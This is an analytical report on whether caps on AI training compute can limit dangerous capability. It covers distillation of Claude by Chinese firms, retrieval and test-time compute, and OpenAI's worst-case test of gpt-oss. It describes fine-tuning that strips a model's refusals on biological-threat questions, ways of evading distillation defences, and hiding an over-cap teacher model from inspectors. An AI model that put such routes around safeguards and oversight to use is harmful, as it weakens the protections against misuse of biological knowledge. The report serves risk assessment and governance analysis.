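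That statement, from February 2026, was the first in a series of public accusations. Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for 150,000.

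In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba, in a letter to the US Senate, of using 25,000 fake accounts. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges between April and June (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported at the time that US export controls didn't cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gave counts for five.

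| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records.

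That month, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". It also says the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. One of its examples is that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the predecessor of the leading open-weight model.

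The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. A compute cap that counts only the student's training run makes the same omission. The advisory is less convincing when it lists GPT-5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the original versions of both, so it could have contributed only to later updates.

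China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its attributions rest largely on records that only it holds. Even if all its counts of exchanges are right, they don't measure what a student model learned. Some of the traffic served other purposes, such as grading a model's answers or cleaning data.

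Interconnects doubted in February that distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese models' success. It judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, while those of Moonshot and MiniMax might amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve post-training meaningfully. But it warned that answers from some teachers unexpectedly make a student worse, so using a teacher's answers well takes research. It also argued that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. A developer can't get those attempts from a teacher, and the compute for them would count toward a cap.

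The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total, which weakens the argument from small numbers. The argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the number of exchanges, so it still holds.

American agencies and companies have concentrated on making distillation harder. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers look for abnormal use, share information with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less valuable. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. By 许's account, the defences cost Anthropic meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. Anthropic warned that distillers could move to less protected models if other companies did not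 adopt similar defences.

Blocking 99 percent of exchanges may still leave enough data to train a small student model. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 million. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Interconnects assumes, they would contain 15 to 38 billion tokens, about the size of the Olmo 3 dataset. The defences would hinder a company trying to keep up with the best models in every area much more than a group that wanted one narrow skill. Martindale notes that purchased conversations are also hard to stop, because the buyer never contacts the developer.

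Keeping a model off the general market seems to have worked better. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public cannot use. This gives some support to the view that a cap can still limit competence, since a treaty could require the owners of models above the cap to restrict access. But as long as such models are on general sale, if a cap doesn't count the teacher's compute, developers under the cap can buy part of the benefit of a training run they could not lawfully carry out.

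### No teacher above the cap exists

If governments adopted a cap before anyone had trained a model above it, the best lawful teacher would be a model at the cap. Distillation could spread that model's abilities and make them cheaper to run, but developers would have no stronger model to distill from.

A rule that counts each run separately would still leave a small loophole, because a developer could use 10^24 FLOP to train a teacher and another 10^24 to train a student. Busbridge and colleagues found that when the teacher's training comes out of the same compute budget, the student always predicts text less well than a model of the same size trained directly with the whole budget. The two runs together should therefore achieve no more than a single run of a little over 2 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute the teacher uses for scoring. The earlier student, whose teacher was trained with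 10^25 FLOP, drew on five times as much compute.

A developer might try to improve models further by using several teachers or by using each student as the next teacher. Some students in the Apple experiments outperformed their teachers, and Interconnects suggests that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Opus partly by learning from it. Neither result shows that a chain of models under a cap could keep improving for long.

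Cheating is a more serious risk. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the compute threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student trained below the threshold. An inspector who examined only the student's training run would find nothing unlawful. The cap's protection therefore depends on inspectors finding the teacher or governments adding its compute to the student's.

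A training-compute cap would come too late to protect against the distillation of abilities that public models already have, but it could still prevent the training of teacher models with weapons-relevant competence that no existing model has.

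## Retrieval tools and computing spent at use

Fine-tuning and distillation change a model's weights, so a cap on training compute can at least include the operations they take. A model's owner can also improve its answers without training, by giving it documents to read or letting it compute for longer before it answers, and such a cap limits neither method.

### How retrieval works

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe a system that answers scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers. Software first cuts the papers into passages of 250 words and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When someone asks a question, four things happen:

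1. The system turns the question into numbers in the same way and finds the 100 passages whose numbers are closest.
2. A second program compares each passage with the question more carefully and ranks them all by relevance.
3. The best five or ten passages go into the language model's input, along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages that support it.

OpenScholar then has the model criticise its draft, search again for anything missing, and revise.

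Reading takes some computing, but very little. Ten passages come to about 3,300 tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs

2 × (8 × 10^9) × 3,300 ≈ 5 × 10^13 FLOP

to read them. It could do this about 19 billion times before it had used as much compute as the MIRI draft allows for training. None of it would count toward the cap.

Retrieval helps most when the user needs a fact that some document states outright. Combining several papers is harder because the model has to detect conflicting findings or differences in what was measured. Finding a mistake in a plan requires knowledge of what the plan should have said, and a search may not return any passage that mentions the mistake.

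### An open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether supplying a text at use could make up for knowledge that their filtered models had never learned. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory and non-experts would find hard, but that anyone would find trivial with the abstract. They then tested each model with and without the abstracts.

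The filtered and unfiltered models all did well when they had the abstract. On these questions, that one relevant paragraph largely made up for the filtered models' missing knowledge, which fine-tuning on 305 million tokens had not fully done. Circuit-broken models tended to fail even when the abstract contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes the subject. But the safeguard gave no protection against a combined attack, in which the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology papers and then showed them the abstracts.

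Pretraining these models took only about one-fortieth of the compute that the MIRI cap allows. Every proposed cap would therefore allow enough compute for a model to learn to read well enough to use an abstract.

The test was easy partly because each model received the right abstract instead of having to find it. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, by contrast, let the model browse the web. The questions were also designed to be trivial with the abstract, so the results don't show that a small model could use a difficult paper.

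### People can search for themselves

O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to their own result. They expect retrieval to add little uplift, because a search tool "could be used by humans directly without the LLM". The objection applies well to their test, because if anyone can answer the questions after reading the abstract, a model that reads it for them saves a few minutes at most.

It is weaker when the literature is hard to understand. A newcomer may not know which terms to search for, may not understand the paper they find, and may not realise that a later one contradicts it. Even for experts, answering a question can take a lot of work beyond finding the papers. In a test of OpenScholar, scientists and doctoral students used ordinary search engines to answer 108 questions in their own fields, taking 56 minutes per answer on average. Sixteen scientists who compared the answers preferred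 OpenScholar's to the experts' 51 percent of the time when it ran on an 8-billion-parameter model, and 70 percent of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o without retrieval about a third of the time.

So a small model with a good search tool could match an hour of an expert's reading, at a computing cost that Asai and colleagues put at a third of a cent per question. But experts judged the answers, and a novice would have more trouble telling a good answer from a bad one. Even a good summary of the literature is not a workable plan. Nature Asia (2026), reporting on the version that *Nature* published in February 2026, notes the researchers' warning that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

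The trials with human participants test the objection more directly, because everyone in them could search the internet. Leading models made novices much more accurate on problems at a computer, so strong models can evidently add something to a search engine for that kind of work. They made no detectable difference to the central tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. It is less clear that a model below the cap would add as much, since that depends on how well it interprets the text it retrieves.

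### Small models with the same documents

*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (Kelber, Jobst and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models understand a text separately from how well they find it. Two of Meta's models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, answered questions about biomedical studies. Without any text, the smaller model scored 64.4 percent and the larger one 64.8 percent. With the relevant abstract, the smaller model scored 62.4 percent and the larger one 75.6 percent, so the larger model made much better use of the same text. The two conditions may not have used exactly the same questions, so the gap between the models is more informative than the change in either one's score.

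Bad search results lowered the models' scores. When both models had to rely on a collection of mostly computer science and physics papers, they scored below 50 percent, which was worse than with no documents.

Asai and colleagues compared models of different sizes on biomedical questions that could each be answered from one paper and computer science questions that each required several. The table shows scores out of 100 with basic retrieval but without OpenScholar's extra training or revision.

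| Model | Biomedicine, alone | Biomedicine, with retrieval | Computer science, alone | Computer science, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 61.5 | 75.2 | 41.9 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 69.5 | 77.4 | 44.9 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.1 | 45.0 | 52.4 |

With retrieval, the smallest model beat GPT-4o without it on both tests. When GPT-4o could search too, the two were level in biomedicine, but GPT-4o's lead in computer science grew from 3.1 points to 5.7. The 70-billion-parameter model's lead over the smallest model shrank on both tests. On questions answerable from one paper, retrieval therefore closed the smallest model's whole gap to GPT-4o and most of its gap to the 70-billion-parameter model. Results were mixed on questions that required several papers.

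More recently, *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 on 250 questions about fusion physics. It reports that retrieval raised Gemma's score from 34.7 to 48.5, mainly by reducing its errors in physics, though Gemma still scored below the four best models. GPT-5.4 barely improved, presumably because it had already learned most of what the retrieved documents contained.

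### Retrieval measured as training compute

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, estimated how much extra training would improve a model as much as retrieval does. They trained five models, all below the MIRI cap, and let each search the collection its training data came from. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

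| Training compute (FLOP) | Score alone | Score with retrieval | Extra training needed to match retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10^21 | 49% | 61% | 5.3 times the compute |
| 1.9 × 10^22 | 60% | 69% | 7.2 times |
| 7.0 × 10^22 | 66% | 74% | 4.7 times |
| 1.7 × 10^23 | 71% | 78% | 4.2 times |
| 7.3 × 10^23 | 76% | 82% | 2.9 times |

With retrieval, the largest model performed like one trained with about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the cap. Removing documents that overlapped with the test questions changed the scores very little, so the gain did not come simply from finding those questions online.

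The benefit shrank for the larger models in this series, but very small models seem unable to use what they find. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with between 30 million and 3 billion parameters. Retrieval made the smallest models assign more probability to the right answer, but it improved the accuracy of the larger ones more, because it raised the right answer's probability further relative to the wrong ones. The two studies are compatible if retrieval helps mid-sized models most, since they can read well but still have a lot to look up. The greatest benefit would then be below 10^24 FLOP.

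The gains from retrieval vary widely between subjects, which an average doesn't show. Fang and colleagues also tested their retrieval system with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Its score rose from 1.5 to 74 percent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but only from 30.6 to 34.8 percent on GPQA, the set of hard science questions that includes GPQA Diamond. The biology score changed by half a point, and the chemistry score rose from 26.4 to 28.6 percent, where guessing would give 25.

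The score also depended on which documents the model could search. On SimpleQA, the same model scored 55 percent with one popular copy of Wikipedia and 69 percent with a copy that kept more of the tables and lists. Adding the other web pages the questions were based on raised the score to 85 percent. For obscure facts, controlling access to a few key documents might therefore be more effective than limiting the model, but only if those documents are not already public.

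### More computing for each answer

A user can also have a model reason at greater length, or make many attempts and keep the best one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. Beyond that point most abilities stop improving, but in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more computing per answer can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

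If the general estimate held for work on weapons, a model trained at the MIRI cap could perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos think the added expense of each answer might discourage developers. That expense would matter to a company with millions of customers, but hardly to someone with a few hundred questions. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. One H100 running at the speed it reaches in training would take about 40 seconds to do a thousand times as much computation. Even if the chip ran ten times slower, as it might when generating text, the answer would take about seven minutes.

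Whether the trade works at all depends on the task. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. A programmer can run a hundred generated programs and keep one that works. Someone who can't check the answers and picks one at random still has a 1 percent chance of being right. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. For laboratory advice, the only reliable check may be an experiment that takes days, so a user can't sort through a hundred suggestions.

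But a model can't work out an obscure fact it never learned, such as a virus's date of discovery, so *p* stays close to zero however many attempts it makes. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, put factual questions to 14 reasoning models without access to outside sources and varied how long the models reasoned. Most showed no consistent improvement. OpenAI's o4-mini produced over eight times as much reasoning with almost no change in accuracy. A few models improved at first. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, for example, gained 3 to 5 points on questions that involved combining several facts, but reasoning for longer brought no further gains.

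Longer reasoning could make answers worse. gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to fall under the MIRI cap, gave more wrong answers on SimpleQA when it reasoned for longer. In 95 percent of the new errors, it had declined to answer when it reasoned for less time. In one case it started with a tentative date, invented details to support it, and ended up confident in the wrong answer. A novice who has a small model reason for longer might get advice that sounds more certain but is no more accurate.

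Retrieval can supply facts the model lacks, so retrieval and repeated sampling work better together. Fang and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer each question several times, with a different selection of documents each time, and took the most common answer. Its MMLU score rose from 71.6 to 82.1 percent, a gain they estimate would otherwise have required at least 11 times the training compute. Retrieval alone was equivalent to about 3.6 times the training compute. But the combined method raised the GPQA chemistry score only from 26.4 to 29.6 percent.

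The 11-fold gain is a serious problem for any cap meant to limit what a model can tell people. The chemistry result suggests that this gain does not reliably predict gains on harder work, and practical skill is even further from what MMLU measures. Searching or computing for longer cannot recover knowledge that nobody wrote down, or show the model what is happening on a laboratory bench. In LabBench, even the strongest models struggled to choose the next experiment although they had the laboratory's records, and a model below the cap would probably do worse.

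## OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

Anyone who has a model's weights can combine the methods described so far by training the model further and then letting it search the web as it answers. OpenAI's staff tried this with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, to estimate the most a malicious user could get from it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

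gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, falls under a cap of 10^25, so the test bears directly on what such a cap would allow. The testers also had skills and resources that few attackers have, including the software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. If they couldn't make the model dangerous, a small group using the same methods probably couldn't either.

### The "High" threshold

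OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous abilities, defines a "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices enough help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create a known biological threat. The definition is about this added help, or uplift, but OpenAI has to judge it largely from benchmark scores. A committee of its staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence.

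OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so o3 was a convenient comparison: a fine-tuned gpt-oss that was less capable than o3 would presumably be below High as well. In July 2025, OpenAI treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry.

### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but knew how to train one further, could collect specialist data, and had a computing budget of at least $1 million. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks related to creating biological threats while it had access to a web browser.

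The budget is what the attacker is assumed to have, and the experiment itself may have cost less. At $4 an hour, $1 million would pay for 250,000 hours on an H100, about 12 percent of the chip time used to train gpt-oss-120b. At 40 percent of the chip's rated speed, that is 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the MIRI draft agreement would allow for post-training. An attacker who spent the whole budget would therefore break the agreement, though a cheaper attempt might not.

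### What the extra training added

OpenAI used four main tests. Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions about things specialists rarely write down. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about biological threats. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both have questions about why a laboratory procedure went wrong, but ProtocolQA uses published procedures and TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that scientists wrote out from their own work. The table gives scores in percent.

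| Test | As released | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 |

The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. Training it to comply raised the score to 62.5 percent. This was the largest jump, and it required no new knowledge of biology.

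Browsing added 8.4 points on Tacit Knowledge, and the biology training then added only 0.3. On the long-form questions, browsing and biology training each added between four and five points. On the two troubleshooting tests, the fully fine-tuned model scored only 1.7 and 2.7 points above the released model.

These small gains are weak evidence that post-training cannot take a model far beyond what it learned in pretraining, because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive reinforcement learning before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues did not expect dramatic changes from more. The experiment measured what an attacker could add to a model that had already been through a leading company's post-training, not how much of the model's ability came from that post-training.

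Wallace and colleagues used more compute on each Tacit Knowledge question by having the model answer it many times and taking the most common answer, but the score did not improve.

### Comparison with o3 and other open models

The next table compares the fine-tuned model with o3 and three other open-weight models. OpenAI removed o3's refusals and let it browse. The three other open-weight models had no browser, and the testers used workarounds when these models refused to answer.

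| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | o3 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 80 |
| Gryphon Free Response | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 36.4 |

The expert scores are calculated in different ways. On Tacit Knowledge, the 80 percent score comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question, while an individual who did better than four-fifths of the experts would score 63 percent. On TroubleshootingBench, 36.4 percent is the score of an individual at that level.

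The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on all four tests, but the gap was sizeable only on the two troubleshooting tests. The study's text puts gpt-oss one point ahead on Tacit Knowledge, which conflicts with the scores in its chart. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also lists o3 as the best model on that test. On the long-form questions, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking scored higher than o3 without extra training, though Wallace and colleagues consider the differences among the open models to be within the noise.

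SecureBio ran four more tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model that could browse. SecureBio also tried longer tasks and questioned the model by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the model less reliable overall than o3 and its answers less thorough. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 depends mostly on troubleshooting and on SecureBio's broader judgment, because the two models were close on tests of knowledge.

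Wallace and colleagues drew 95 percent confidence intervals on their charts without printing the numbers, and they describe some of the intervals as several points wide. A rough check is possible from the number of questions. If a model scores *s* on *n* questions, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about

1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*).

ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score of 28.2 percent has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way. TroubleshootingBench has 52 questions, so its margin is about 12 points. The gains from fine-tuning on these tests are far too small to distinguish from chance. o3's 11-point lead on ProtocolQA is more convincing, particularly because both models answered the same questions, but it is less certain than it looks.

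Wallace and colleagues nevertheless call gpt-oss's lead over the other open models on TroubleshootingBench statistically significant. Their intervals must be narrower than this formula gives, perhaps because they mainly reflect how much a model's answers vary between attempts. Asking each question repeatedly reduces the error from that variation, but not the error from having only 52 questions.

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after the fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues thought releasing the model might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open models, and OpenAI released it.

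### How close this came to the worst case

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them. This barely weakens OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss, because the stronger the rivals are, the less gpt-oss adds to what attackers can already do. But it matters for a compute cap, because DeepSeek-R1 also falls under a cap of 10^25 FLOP and scored 74.4 percent on the long-form questions without browsing or biology training. The most dangerous model possible under such a cap in 2025 may therefore not have been OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss.

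gpt-oss can't interpret images, and OpenAI says this limits its use in a laboratory, where people often have to judge what they see. An image-reading model trained with the same compute might be more helpful. The tests also measured only the model's answers, with no novices trying to use them.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a better attempt might have raised the capability of gpt-oss itself further. Their specialist data were limited, their tools were fairly simple, and they did not try restoring material that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They doubt that restoring it would bring quick gains, because gpt-oss performed about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's pretraining but had not done so for o4-mini. This result also weakens the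 earlier suggestion that gpt-oss would make a poor teacher of hazardous biology.

The experiment probably overstates the danger from most attackers, though. Wallace and colleagues note that preparing some of the data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

Under the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP, the relevant model is the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI did not put it through the biology fine-tuning. It was clearly weaker than the larger model on general tests, scoring 71.5 percent against 80.1 on GPQA Diamond and 6.7 percent against 16.8 on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. A search tool can make up for much of a gap in factual recall, so the SimpleQA result is a weaker guide to what the model could do with a browser. When both models could use tools, the gap on GPQA Diamond narrowed only slightly, from 8.6 points to 6.7.

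### METR's review

OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, so it asked outsiders to check its methods. One of them, the nonprofit evaluator METR, reviewed how OpenAI fine-tuned and tested the model, but did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR published an account of its review in October 2025.

OpenAI would consider only recommendations about bringing out or measuring dangerous abilities that its staff could carry out within 14 working days. The early draft that METR saw contained preliminary results for o4-mini rather than gpt-oss. METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve the published account. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper.

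METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. METR reasoned that a model's score on this test could be especially important in OpenAI's decision on whether to classify it as High. METR asked OpenAI to check the test and to train the model on additional problems like those in it. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so it corrected the test and retested all the models. It also added the training problems.

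METR judged that OpenAI fully carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and eight of the 17 overall. The sixth urgent recommendation was to provide clear criteria for High, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process", and later said that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

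Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored 28 percent on ProtocolQA and that experts scored 54 percent, but they can't tell what score would have changed OpenAI's decision. A government would have to define such a threshold before basing a legal limit on it.

METR also points out that a biology start-up with more money than the imagined attacker might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which others could then misuse without paying for the training. METR considers this case important, but the test excluded it and METR was not asked to assess the risk.

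### Open-weight models since the test

o3 is no longer close to the best in biology. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives its score on the Virology Capabilities Test as 43.8 percent, compared with 22.1 percent for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialties. SecureBio (2026) measured 52.0 percent, plus or minus 0.3, for a version of GPT-5.5 that it tested in April 2026. On the same test, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 54 percent for OpenAI's next flagship. Both models outscored every expert who had taken the test.

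Those models are closed and have safeguards, though imperfect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66 percent of the high-risk requests in one of SecureBio's tests. After Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further, it refused almost nothing.

Governments have tested newer open-weight models mainly for their hacking ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, on cybersecurity, programming, mathematics and general scientific knowledge, but not on help with biological weapons. CAISI (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute assessed Kimi K3 mainly on cybersecurity, and the UK institute did the same with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

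The best clue from this work is indirect. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found its general ability about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). That would put it level with the leading models of August 2025, which came after both o3 and the first product that OpenAI treated as High. Its lag in biology may be longer, and the comparison doesn't show whether DeepSeek trained the model with less than 10^25 FLOP.

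Algorithmic progress is another reason to expect that models under the cap have overtaken o3. Sixteen months passed between the release of gpt-oss and December 2026. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 would match one trained with about four times as much compute when gpt-oss came out. With MIRI's central estimate of a twentyfold fall a year, the factor would be more than 50. gpt-oss was already close to o3 on tests of knowledge, and its remaining gaps were 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench.

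So models under 10^25 FLOP had roughly reached o3's level on some biology tests by August 2025, and a newer one has probably now reached it on troubleshooting too. This is an inference, because the government evaluations of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not test troubleshooting. SecureBio now runs a public dashboard of biology scores for models from nine companies, all tested with the same settings. Its comparisons are therefore fairer than OpenAI's, in which only some models had a browser, but standard tests don't measure what an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning.

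None of these evaluations shows that a model under 10^25 FLOP has crossed a developer's own danger threshold. Developers also define their thresholds differently. In November 2026, the Chinese developer Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Its thresholds depend on what a model can do, but also on where people use it, who might misuse it and how well society could cope. Neither a benchmark score nor training compute alone could settle whether a model had crossed such a threshold.

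Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They also warned against judging each release only by how much it adds to the models already public, because a series of small steps could reach High without any one release looking like a major advance.

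## Counting and policing post-training under a cap

Governments could respond by changing what a cap counts. Lawmakers and researchers have drafted several rules that add fine-tuning, and sometimes distillation, to a model's training compute. Finding the training these rules cover is much harder than writing them, because a fine-tuning job can be small enough to run on one chip.

### An example just under the cap

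Suppose a developer trains a model with 15 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb this takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model is just under a cap of 10^24. Somebody could then improve it in any of these ways:

- **Specialist literature:** fine-tune it on 100 million tokens of one field's papers, which takes 9 × 10^18 FLOP.
- **A teacher's answers:** fine-tune it on 20 billion tokens written by DeepSeek-V3, a larger model. The fine-tuning takes 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 uses another 1.5 × 10^21 to write the text.
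- **Large retraining:** train it on about 1.3 trillion more tokens of general text, which takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

A cap that counted only pretraining would allow all of them, because the model's official total would stay at 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

### The European Union's count

The EU's AI Act applies its threshold of 10^25 FLOP to the "cumulative" compute used in training. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says this covers everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) extend the count past release. A developer whose model starts below the threshold must track the total throughout the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks if it passes 10^25.

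The count includes compute spent on outputs the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on only the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. A developer who merges several models or starts from existing weights also has to count the compute used to train them.

In distillation, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count toward the cap. Neither does the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. In the example, the 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP that DeepSeek-V3 used to generate the text would count if the developer kept the text private, but not if it were already public.

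If a cap of 10^24 FLOP used this method, the large retraining would exceed it, bringing the total to 1.02 × 10^24. The specialist literature and the teacher's answers would barely change the total. A cumulative count does little to restrain small models. The earlier 7-billion-parameter model, at 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, could receive more than 40 times its original training compute before reaching the cap.

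Europe has a looser rule for those who modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below that level. For the example model, a third is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice what the large retraining uses.

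Outsiders often don't know how much compute it took to train the original model. If they can't estimate it, they use a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. The higher figure, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is about what DeepSeek used for all of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

The one-third rule determines who has to do the paperwork for a modified model, and the Commission presents it as a way to avoid burdening small developers. It was not meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so a treaty with that aim could not adopt it unchanged.

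### American rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set the first American threshold, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It did not say whether fine-tuning counted. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts. California's SB 1047 would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a model already above 10^26 operations using at least 3 × 10^25 more, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

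California passed a narrower law in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, and the total explicitly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention the compute used to train a teacher model.

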